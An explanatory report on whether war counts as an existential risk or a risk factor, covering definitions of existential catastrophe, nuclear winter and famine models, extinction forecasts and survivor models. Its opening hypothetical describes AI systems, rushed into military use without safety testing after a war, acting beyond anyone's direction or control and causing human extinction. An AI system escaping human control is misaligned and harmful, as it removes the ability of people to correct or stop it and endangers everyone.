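# Extinction-level conflict and conflict as a risk factor: where the line falls and what it means for classifying AI risks

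## The two ways a war can threaten humanity's future

The study of existential risk concerns events that could end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A war could itself be such an event, or it could leave the world more exposed to a later one, such as an engineered pandemic or the failure of a powerful AI system.

Suppose a war between nuclear-armed states spreads until every large power has joined it. The warring states fire most of their missiles, and one of them, facing defeat, releases an engineered pathogen. Smoke from burning cities ruins harvests for years. Famine and disease kill everyone who survived the missiles.

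Now suppose a different war kills twenty million people and ends in a ceasefire. Trade resumes and both sides rebuild their cities. But each side is convinced that whoever first hands its forces over to advanced AI systems will win the next war, so each drops the safety testing that would slow it down. Ten years after the ceasefire, those systems begin to act in ways that nobody can direct or stop, and humanity goes extinct.

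Both histories contain a war and both end in human extinction, but it would be odd to say that the war that ended in a ceasefire killed everyone. Most people survived it, and a careless enough government might have deployed the same systems in peacetime. The question is whether to classify war as an existential risk, alongside asteroids and pandemics, or as a condition that makes such risks worse. The answer affects what one counts when estimating the danger of war. It depends on how existential catastrophe is defined, since a war could be the worst event in history and still not meet the definition.

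### Existential and global catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a disaster affects one person, a local group, or all of humanity and its successors, which he calls global. Intensity is whether the disaster is endurable, meaning people can recover from it or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning it kills them or cripples them for good. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal. Such a disaster would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

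Bostrom himself applied the scheme to wars. A world war with conventional weapons would be global but endurable. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities under attack, but it would not permanently thwart humanity. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have caused damage wide and lasting enough to do so. A war's place in the scheme therefore depends on whether humanity could recover from it, and that depends a good deal on the weapons.

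The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. He gave these definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of the same name (2020). He uses "potential" to mean the value of the best futures that humanity could still realistically reach. A disaster can close off those futures without killing everyone, and the book distinguishes three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which survivors never rebuild civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible state, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow. Writers on the subject call it lock-in when a regime or a set of values becomes permanent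 in this way.

A war could in principle lead to extinction, unrecoverable collapse or a lasting dystopia. Dystopia is the least obvious of these outcomes, but *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that an authoritarian victor might use digital surveillance to entrench its power worldwide. In this report, an extinction-level conflict is a war whose own effects end in human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. (80,000 Hours uses "extinction-level war" more narrowly, for a war that kills everyone.) Tyranny after a victory falls outside the term because the lasting damage comes from how the victor rules.

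Ord deliberately leaves the threshold for an existential catastrophe vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that he includes cases in which some minor kinds of flourishing survive or a remote chance of recovery remains. The post proposes adding "the vast majority" of humanity's potential to the definition, so that nobody reads it as requiring total destruction. Under that wording, a war that left the world permanently somewhat poorer or less free would do enormous harm but would not be an existential catastrophe.

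Permanence is also hard to judge, because survivors of a war could not know whether industry would return in five hundred years. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the point with a totalitarian takeover that looks permanent but may turn out to be short. If the definition depends on how things actually turn out, nobody can be sure at the time whether a catastrophe has occurred. She leans towards defining it instead by a loss of expected value, which is roughly how much worse the future looks, on the available evidence, given that the event happens. By that definition, a war that made recovery very unlikely would already count, even if distant descendants did eventually recover.

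Greaves also gives a case that bears on the ceasefire war. You help somebody across the road, which slightly alters who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later the result is a permanent dictatorship. If an existential catastrophe is any event that brings about the loss of most of the future's value, then helping that person was one. She does not think this result is clearly wrong, but anyone who finds it strange could count only losses that follow from an event by a reasonably robust or predictable chain of causes. A reckless arms race after a war is much more predictable than a dictatorship after helping somebody across the road, but much less certain than famine after the destruction of the world's harvests. The ceasefire war therefore lies somewhere in between, and neither "catastrophe" nor "harmless antecedent" fully describes it.

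For such cases Ord introduced the existential risk factor, a condition or event that raises the probability of existential catastrophe from other causes. War between great powers is the standard example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use it to explain the idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They write that such a war might not itself be a source of existential risk, but could push states to use weapons of mass destruction or fund new and more dangerous ones. Ord gave the same example in an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, and guessed that perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk would disappear if great power war could be ruled out. 80,000 Hours treats war both as a possible cause of catastrophe and as something that worsens other dangers.

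The bar for a global catastrophe is much lower. Convergence Analysis quotes a loose definition from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who describe a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. World War II did that. Ord mentions a stricter test, the death of at least 10% of all people in a single disaster, which World War II did not come close to meeting. The Black Death may have met it, since it killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse. Today a war would have to kill about 800 million people to pass the 10% test, and more than seven billion would still be alive. Even a war that killed billions might leave enough people, knowledge and working infrastructure for a recovery, which would make it a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

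*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to this ranking. It argues that Bostrom sets the bar unnecessarily high and so relegates the great historical episodes of mass violence to a lesser class. Bostrom did write that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, but he also described the worst disasters of the past, including both world wars, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which understandably offended readers. The objection concerns how much such violence should matter, so it does not undermine the distinction between what humanity can recover from and what it cannot. One can draw that distinction without treating a war that kills seventy million people as minor.

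### Measuring the size of a war

The severity, or size, of a war has at least three common measures: battle deaths, total deaths, and the share of a population killed. The choice of measure greatly changes how past wars compare with extinction. The World War II figures below come from 80,000 Hours, and the ratios are calculated from them using a present world population of about eight billion.

| Measure | World War II | A war that killed everyone today | Ratio |
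|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths, set against all deaths | almost 17 million | 8 billion | nearly 500 |
| Total deaths | 66 million | 8 billion | about 120 |
| Share of world population | about 3% | 100% | about 33 |

The largest ratio is the least trustworthy because it compares soldiers killed in battle with all of humanity, and no war would kill every civilian in combat. World War II killed roughly four people in total for each battle death. At the same proportion, a war of extinction would cause about two billion battle deaths, which is again about 120 times the World War II figure. 80,000 Hours makes a similar correction, but assumes one civilian death per soldier and arrives at just over four billion battle deaths. This matters in practice because Correlates of War, a dataset researchers commonly use to study wars since 1816, records only battle deaths, so anyone who extrapolates from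 it to extinction has to decide how many battle deaths extinction would correspond to.

The figures 120 and 33 differ because the world now has more than three times as many people as it did in the 1940s. Total deaths are the better guide to how much more killing a war of extinction would involve, but population share better measures how much of humanity past wars killed.

The choice of measure also changes which war was the worst. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 was the worst since 1816 by battle deaths as a share of the belligerents' populations, with 30 soldiers killed for every 1,000 citizens. Including civilians, Paraguay may have lost about a quarter of its people, though historians dispute the figure. Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5% of the world's population, roughly three times the share killed in World War II. By that measure, extinction would be only about ten times worse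 than Genghis Khan's conquests, but the ratio doesn't measure how hard it would have been to kill the other nine-tenths. None of these measures captures unrecoverable collapse, which depends on what the survivors can do as well as how many there are.

No past war came close to causing extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Until 1945, no army had a weapon that could devastate whole countries in hours, and Genghis Khan's conquests took two decades. Large parts of the world always escaped the fighting. World War II killed about 3% of the world's population and left some economies strong enough to pay for rebuilding others. The United States spent the equivalent of $150 billion today on western Europe's recovery under the Marshall Plan. The world's population kept growing, and the world economy is now more than ten times as large as it was at the end of the war.

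Bostrom names the first atomic explosion as the first human-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom holds that a risk is real, for the purposes of decision-making, if the best knowledge at the time leaves some chance of disaster. World War II was the background to that bomb, as Ord told Fitch. So on Bostrom's account, the deadliest war in history did briefly put humanity's whole future at stake through a new technology, much as the ceasefire war does.

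### Great power war and international tension

A great power war is a direct war between the most powerful states. There is no standard list of great powers. Scholars of international relations often judge by military strength, which tracks economic size, and 80,000 Hours counts the United States, China, Russia and India. It classes a conflict as a great power war when at least one of the four is on each side and the fighting causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

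The definition of great power war specifies who fights and sets only a low minimum for deaths. A border war between China and India with 1,500 dead would qualify. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan that killed tens of millions would not, unless another of the four great powers joined on Pakistan's side. The political scientist Jack Levy reserves the term "general war" for larger conflicts, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. A "great power war" would probably be far smaller than World War II, so a forecast of one should not be read as a forecast of anything near extinction.

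80,000 Hours defines international tension as a "shared worry about an imminent conflict" between states, a definition it takes from the political scientist Barry O'Neill. It imagines a meter that would read high during a world war and low in the years after the Soviet Union fell. In 1974, three researchers proposed a similar measure, which would compare states' military spending with the amount one would have predicted. 80,000 Hours knows of no attempt to develop the idea further.

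Tension needs separate treatment from war because it can do harm even when no war follows. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after it signed the 1972 treaty against them, and accidental releases from its research facilities killed dozens of people. Tension also made false alarms more dangerous, because leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe a warning of one. The rivalry drove the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and a war between the two countries using these weapons might have killed billions.

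## Could a war kill everyone? Nuclear war as the test case

A war causes human extinction only if its effects leave nobody alive, or too few people to continue the species.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews research on what could cause human extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, everywhere people live, and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time. Nuclear war is the obvious test case because the weapons exist and scientists have modelled their effects on the climate since the early 1980s.

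### How few survivors count as extinction

A forecast of "too few people to continue the species" needs a specific number. For its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In a world of eight billion, that is fewer than one survivor per 1.6 million people. The institute defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 80 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them.

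5,000 is close to some guesses at the minimum viable population, the smallest group that could keep reproducing over the long run. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, had a minimum of 1,000 to 5,000 in mind when he estimated the chance of extinction. The number is only a rough guide, because it also matters how spread out the survivors are. Five thousand people farming one island could probably carry on, but the same number scattered across the world in bands of thirty might die out within a few generations.

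The table shows each group's median forecast for the two outcomes by 2100. The questions covered any use of nuclear weapons, including by terrorists. The last column divides the second forecast by the first, which gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought extinction would be if a nuclear catastrophe happened.

| Forecasters | More than 10% of humanity killed | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
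|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 1 in 15 |
| General experts on existential risk | 7.24% | 0.7% | 1 in 10 |
| Experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 1 in 42 |
| Public survey | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |

Every group thought that a nuclear catastrophe would probably not cause extinction. The superforecasters' and nuclear experts' estimates differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but seven for extinction. The institute's staff suggest that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear war. The short-range forecasts are consistent with this, since the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 and the nuclear experts gave 4.5%. But the expert samples were tiny, with thirteen nuclear experts answering the questions in the table and only four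 answering the one about 2030.

The forecasters also had very little history to work from. Some put the past rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team reported that this choice could change a forecast by a factor of ten or more. Many also considered Cold War near misses, but had to guess how close each had come to war.

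Nuclear weapons account for a much larger share of the forecast risk of catastrophe than of the forecast risk of extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes. The nuclear experts' figures for nuclear weapons are roughly two-fifths of the first number and less than a tenth of the second. The superforecasters' totals, 9% and 1%, give similar proportions.

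### From detonation to famine

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues modelled the famine that would follow six nuclear wars of different sizes. The first five are wars between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and warheads also hit cities in China. The table's last column gives the number of people who would have no food by the end of the second year.

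| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
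| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Even in the largest war, the explosions themselves would kill about 5% of humanity, half the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. Radioactive contamination would mostly affect soil and water near the detonations. A nuclear war would have to change the climate to endanger people on the other side of the world.

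The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast wave damages buildings and starts more fires. With enough fuel and favourable weather, these fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire with a strong column of rising air above it. Where there is less fuel, the fire is more likely to advance as a line driven by the wind.

How long the soot stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and other processes remove it within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the black particles, which warm the air around them and rise further.

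Soot at that height blocks sunlight and cools the ground. In the simulations by Xia and colleagues, the average temperature over the world's cropland falls by at most 1.5°C in the smallest war and 14.8°C in the largest. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler than now during the last ice age. The cooling is deepest in the first two years and lasts for more than ten. Rainfall also drops.

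Crops then fail because they ripen late or the cold damages them. Worldwide, calories from the main crops fall by 7% in the smallest war, by up to half in the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90% in the largest. After the largest war, most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people by the end of the second year.

How many people starve also depends on what the survivors do. The famine figures in the table assume that countries stop trading food, that food stores run out within a year, and that each country diverts half of its animal feed to human use. If people shared food equally across the world, wasted none of it and ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough, but there would still be more than half of what humanity needs to survive.

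Xia and colleagues left out adaptations that would reduce the famine, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight. They also left out effects that would worsen it, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser and stronger ultraviolet light from damage to the ozone layer. Their totals are therefore best read as the results of particular scenarios.

### The dispute over soot

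All of these figures assume a certain amount of soot in the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree sharply about whether a war would put that much there. The best-known challenge is *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons.

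The Los Alamos group began by simulating five million tonnes of soot placed at a height of about 9 to 13 kilometres, as earlier studies had done, and found much the same cooling. When they then simulated the fires, these produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority of it never rose above the weather, which reaches up to about 12 kilometres. Rain and other processes removed it quickly, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the opposite conclusions of the Los Alamos group and the university scientists to differences in how they treat the source of the soot and what kind of fire they expect.

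Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and colleagues objected that the simulated area had too little to burn and too much wind, and that the simulation ended too soon. They also objected that the model left out the heat released when moisture in rising air condenses into cloud, which would carry soot higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues ran further simulations with a range of fuel loads and defended their choice of wind speed and simulation length. They agreed that the effect of cloud formation needed more research.

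They also conceded that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one would be unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. If they are right, a small war in South Asia is much less likely to cause a worldwide famine. The argument is harder to apply to the war that matters most for extinction, one between the United States and Russia, which would involve thousands of larger weapons and cities built differently.

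Other models add to the uncertainty. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), the soot blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated between 12 and 24 million tonnes of soot in a Canadian climate model not previously used for this purpose. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and disappeared within a year. With the smallest amount, the world's surface warmed slightly in the first summer before a long period of cooling.

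These results for a small war may understate the danger of a large one. When Cheung and colleagues doubled the soot, the amount reaching the higher layer rose by more than two and a half times, because a larger quantity of soot warms the air more, which lifts the soot more effectively. The model became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so they could not test the 150-million-tonne case. The work is also a preprint, and the model represents the stratosphere only coarsely.

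*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that the US Congress requested from the National Academies. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how any particular war would affect the climate. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is greatest for the fires and their smoke, and for how human societies would respond. Researchers know little about how much combustible material a modern city contains, or how much soot rain would wash out as the smoke rises.

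The committee also questioned the assumption in some earlier studies that countries would fire every weapon they owned. It thought about half was more likely. The largest war it proposed for future modelling uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the 150-million-tonne case. A war of that size is less likely to produce as much soot, although the total also depends on the targets and the size of the weapons.

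Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that nuclear war would severely disrupt the climate, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly questioned this. He suspects that institutional interest has shaped the laboratory scientists' judgement, since severe climate effects would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. Some forecasters in the tournament instead suspected bias among nuclear winter researchers, noting that many of them have campaigned for arms control.

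Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither is evidence of how high the soot would go. Running the competing models on the same fires would be much more informative, and the National Academies committee recommended a programme of these comparisons. A United Nations scientific panel is also studying the effects of nuclear war and, according to Ross, should publish its report in 2027. It will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

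### Who would be left

If the most pessimistic of these models is right and 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, about 1.4 billion people would still have enough food at the end of the second year, Xia and colleagues estimate. That is more than 250,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. More people would die, because the cold lasts for years and the estimate assumes that each country shares out its food efficiently. But the study's headline result, that more than five billion people could die, is still far short of extinction.

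Many of the survivors would be in the Southern Hemisphere, because most of the likely targets are in the north and most of the smoke would start there. In the simulations, Australia can still feed itself after the largest war, because it relies heavily on wheat, and its wheat harvest falls only slightly or even grows. New Zealand also does better than most countries. But the crop model ignores killing frosts, and both countries might receive large numbers of refugees. Both would also lose their imports. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines what New Zealand could grow if all its trade stopped, including with Australia.

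Survivors could also fish the sea. Oceans cool more slowly than land, and marine life would suffer less than crops. Wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat, so fishing could not save most of humanity, but that share is enough to feed more than thirty million people. Even a hundredth of today's catch could feed over 300,000, sixty times the threshold for extinction.

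Stored food would help in the first year, and for longer if governments rationed it. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes diets that could keep people healthy after 150 million tonnes of soot, using foods suited to a dark, cold world. The number of people they could feed would depend on how much industry, energy and trade survived the war. A few small communities would need much less of all three than a whole country.

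Extinction would require all of these refuges to fail. *The extinction tournament*, an essay on the forecasts, argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the explosions and probably the nuclear winter too. Some places named by the tournament's forecasters are less convincing. The Arctic tundra, for example, is an unlikely target, but food would be hard to find there then.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on existential risk, asked Luke Oman to estimate the chance of extinction. Oman estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that the 150-million-tonne case would leave no one alive, given that the war happens and produces that much soot. He expected the survivors to live on fish and less productive farming, with little or no fuel or fertiliser. He thought the deciding factor was whether people in the Southern Hemisphere could get through the cold. Two colleagues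 he consulted gave no figures but also thought extinction very improbable.

### How far to trust the estimates

Oman based his estimate largely on Toba, a volcano in Indonesia that erupted more than 70,000 years ago. He reasoned that Toba may have cooled the climate about as much as a nuclear winter would, and that humans survived it with far less technology. But he added that newer studies suggested Toba caused less cooling than he had assumed. If that milder cooling had nearly wiped out humanity, a nuclear winter would be more dangerous than he thought. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites later evidence that Toba probably did not bring humans close to extinction. Even so, if the cooling was mild, the fact that humans survived it is little evidence that they would survive a more severe nuclear winter.

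A more general problem is that the chance of an error in the reasoning can far exceed an estimate this small. If there is a 1% chance that nuclear winter would be much worse than the models predict, and a 1% chance that everyone would die in that case, these alone give a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which is the top of Oman's range. Oman agreed that the models were very uncertain, and said he had no good feel for how much harder it is to kill 100% of people than 99%, which the whole estimate depends on.

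The same difficulty affects the lowest published figure. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* puts the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. It starts with a 1.31% annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, then assumes a 4.22% chance that the resulting war would leave the world with too little food and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 2 billion per year. The essay then takes the geometric mean of this result and a far smaller one derived from deaths in past wars, which brings the estimate down to 6 in a trillion.

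Some of those steps rest on evidence. The 4.22%, for instance, allows for both sides of the soot dispute, whose results differ by a factor of almost 70 when the essay converts them into soot per kiloton. The one-in-a-million step is much harder to check, since no famine on that scale has ever happened. It is also ten to a hundred times lower than Oman's estimate for his worst case. The essay warns readers to be sceptical of any model that produces such a low risk. It gives the example of a model that put the chance of the 2009 recession at one in a trillion, where the real danger would have been that the model was wrong.

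The tournament's forecasts have the opposite problem. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median comes to about 1 in 100,000 per year, more than a million times the essay's figure. Their implied chance of extinction given a nuclear catastrophe, about 1 in 54, is also far above Oman's, even though Oman was considering a much worse disaster than the death of 10% of humanity. The superforecasters may have been allowing for errors in the models or for larger arsenals later in the century, but people also find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. The public's median forecast for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030 and still 1% by 2050, so respondents seem to have used 1% to mean "unlikely" rather than calculating a probability.

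Arsenals may also change. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agrees that today's weapons would be very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but argues the chance could be much higher after a new arms race. He puts the Cold War peak at more than 70,000 weapons, compared with about 14,000 when he wrote, and the world is much richer now. At his figure of $20 million per weapon, 70,000 new ones would cost $1.4 trillion, or about two years of American military spending at the time, not counting the missiles to carry them.

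Soot would not increase in proportion to the number of weapons, because there are a limited number of cities to burn. Oman thought the extent of the Southern Hemisphere's involvement in a war would matter more than the number of weapons. An arms race that led states to target the south would threaten the places where people are most likely to survive.

The evidence is strong enough to be fairly confident that a nuclear war with today's arsenals would leave survivors, but not to give a precise probability of extinction. The gap between estimates of one in ten thousand and one in a trillion comes mostly from how people treat the unknowns, and more accurate climate models would only partly close it.

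### What engineered pathogens would change

Nuclear weapons do their damage where they are aimed, and the soot eventually clears. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading after a single release, even if the countries at war have made peace or no longer exist. It could also reach neutral countries. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it conceivable that some states are still developing biological weapons in secret, despite the treaty against them.

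To cause extinction, a pathogen would still have to reach everyone. By one estimate, diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the Indigenous population, among the worst known cases. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could by itself cause human extinction.

Engineers might produce a disease worse than any that nature has. In one scenario in the literature, a disease with a long incubation period and no early symptoms spreads to most of humanity before anyone notices. An island's simplest defence is to close its ports when it hears of an outbreak, but by then it would be too late. The disease would not reach people who had no visitors during the months it spread unnoticed. A war might increase their number by stopping flights and shipping, although it would also destroy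 hospitals and laboratories that could have helped everyone else.

Expert estimates also differ on engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one assessment that calls the chance of extinction from one extremely low, though not zero. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the coming century at 1 in 30, about thirty times his figure for nuclear war. Both of his figures include existential catastrophes other than extinction.

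Some proposed organisms might spread without human contact. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria, synthetic cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. They argued that such bacteria would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria could also live in soil and water, they might in time reach an island that no ship had visited and attack its people, crops and livestock.

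## When survivors never recover: collapse as the second threshold

Extinction-level conflicts include wars whose survivors never rebuild industrial civilisation, which makes the category's boundary hard to draw. Someone could in principle check for survivors a few decades after a war, but calling a collapse "unrecoverable" is a claim about the centuries that follow, and possibly about the next ten thousand years.

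### Collapse, dying out and stagnation

People who fear the aftermath of a great war may mean that civilisation would collapse, that the survivors would die out, or that the survivors would live on but never rebuild industry. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

Luisa Rodriguez (2020) studied the first two in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* She defines civilisational collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems producing little or nothing for more than six months. These systems include industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government. The collapse need not be permanent, so a civilisation could collapse in this sense and be recovering a year later.

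In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish completed extinction from the stage before it, when some people are alive but can no longer sustain a population. Stagnation differs from both because the survivors have children and may live tolerable lives, but never regain industry.

How much survivors would have to regain is open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse irreversible if people permanently lose the capacity to restore "a viable human civilizational future". They say recovery need not reproduce today's technology, and they set no numerical threshold. By their standard, a stable and learned farming world might count as recovered even if it never regained industry, whereas under a definition that requires industry, the same outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

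Someone can expect civilisation to collapse and still think extinction very unlikely, as one of Rodriguez's milder cases shows. In it, a pandemic kills half of humanity but damages no infrastructure. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. A commenter on her essay went further, arguing that the survivors could run the better half of the world's farms and power plants, and that farming makes up only about 5% of the world economy. Another commenter replied that workers would stay at home while the disease was spreading, and that the military could not replace them. But even if the second commenter is right and industry stops, about four billion people would still be alive.

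### Rodriguez's survivor model

In Rodriguez's worst case, a global war with nuclear and biological weapons wrecks infrastructure, cools the climate and kills 99.99% of humanity, leaving about 800,000 people. She asks whether these survivors would die out within roughly a generation.

She begins with food. The world's remaining stocks could in theory feed so few people for at least fifty years, but much of the food would spoil long before then, and she expects supplies to last several years or decades. During this "grace period", a term she takes from the writer Lewis Dartnell, survivors could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Some would already know how to farm, since between one and two billion people now live by subsistence farming.

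The survivors would also need partners. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population at between 100 and 1,000 people, which is lower than the range Luke Oman had in mind. If everyone lived in bands of ten, no band would be large enough on its own. But she roughly estimates that a band would only have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, if the survivors were looking for each other and had no sea or mountains in the way. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people to the same places, and survivors could signal with fires or radios.

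Falling below the minimum would not make extinction certain either. Rodriguez cites research tracing today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

She then divides the survivors into equal groups. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is *pⁿ*. The table applies this to 800,000 survivors.

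| Number of groups | People in each group | Each group's chance of dying out | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

If 80 groups each have an independent 90% chance of dying out, for example, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.0002. Rodriguez means these assumptions to be pessimistic, since she thinks the highest reasonable figure is 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. She concludes that extinction would be "fairly unlikely" in this case. She guesses that it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

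The model is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising each group's risk from 90% to 99% makes extinction about two thousand times more likely, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a 90% risk from a 99% one for ten thousand people in a ruined world. The number of groups matters just as much. Eight large groups are far more likely to all fail than eighty smaller ones, even if each large group is safer.

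Summaries of the result can easily omit these conditions. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh, 2022) reports that the risk exceeds 1 in 5,000 only with about 80 groups that each have a 90% or greater chance of dying out, or about 800 groups at 99%. But Rodriguez's example of eight groups at 80% gives a risk of 17%. Clare's summary also leaves out the assumption that the groups' fates are independent, on which all of the small numbers depend.

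### What happens if the groups share a fate

Rodriguez says her calculation underestimates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, but she thinks independence is a fairly safe assumption after a war this severe. The survivors would be scattered and travel little, and the war would have damaged some regions much more than others. A drought in South America would not harm a group in New Zealand. Even fallout would be patchy. She scales down an older estimate to today's arsenals and suggests that fallout might be lethal across up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land.

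However, a severe cooling of the climate would affect every group at once, and so might a pathogen that persisted after the war. The next table shows how much this could matter. Every row has 80 groups, each with an overall 90% chance of dying out, so the rows differ only in how closely the groups' fates are linked. The shared shocks are illustrations, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

| What links the groups | Chance that all 80 die out |
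|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02% |
| A 1% chance of a shock that kills every group | 1% |
| A 10% chance of harsh conditions, in which each group's risk is 99% instead of 89% | 4.5% |
| A 50% chance of harsh conditions, in which each group's risk is 99% instead of 81% | 22% |
| All groups share a single fate | 90% |

In the third row, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, in the harsh conditions and 0.89⁸⁰, or less than 1 in 10,000, in the milder ones. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives about 4.5%, almost all of it from the harsh conditions. That is roughly two hundred times the figure for independent groups.

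Having more groups of survivors does not help against a shock that reaches all of them. If something has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction is at least 1% whether there are eighty groups or eight thousand. The important question is therefore which shocks could reach everybody.

The cold would be milder in the Southern Hemisphere, and Rodriguez expects it to last at most ten years, which makes it a less convincing candidate. The danger is greater if the cold leaves only one habitable region. If all the survivors were in one part of Australia, a single drought or weapon could reach all of them. Rodriguez thinks such concentration is very unlikely, but if it happened, her argument from scattered groups would no longer apply.

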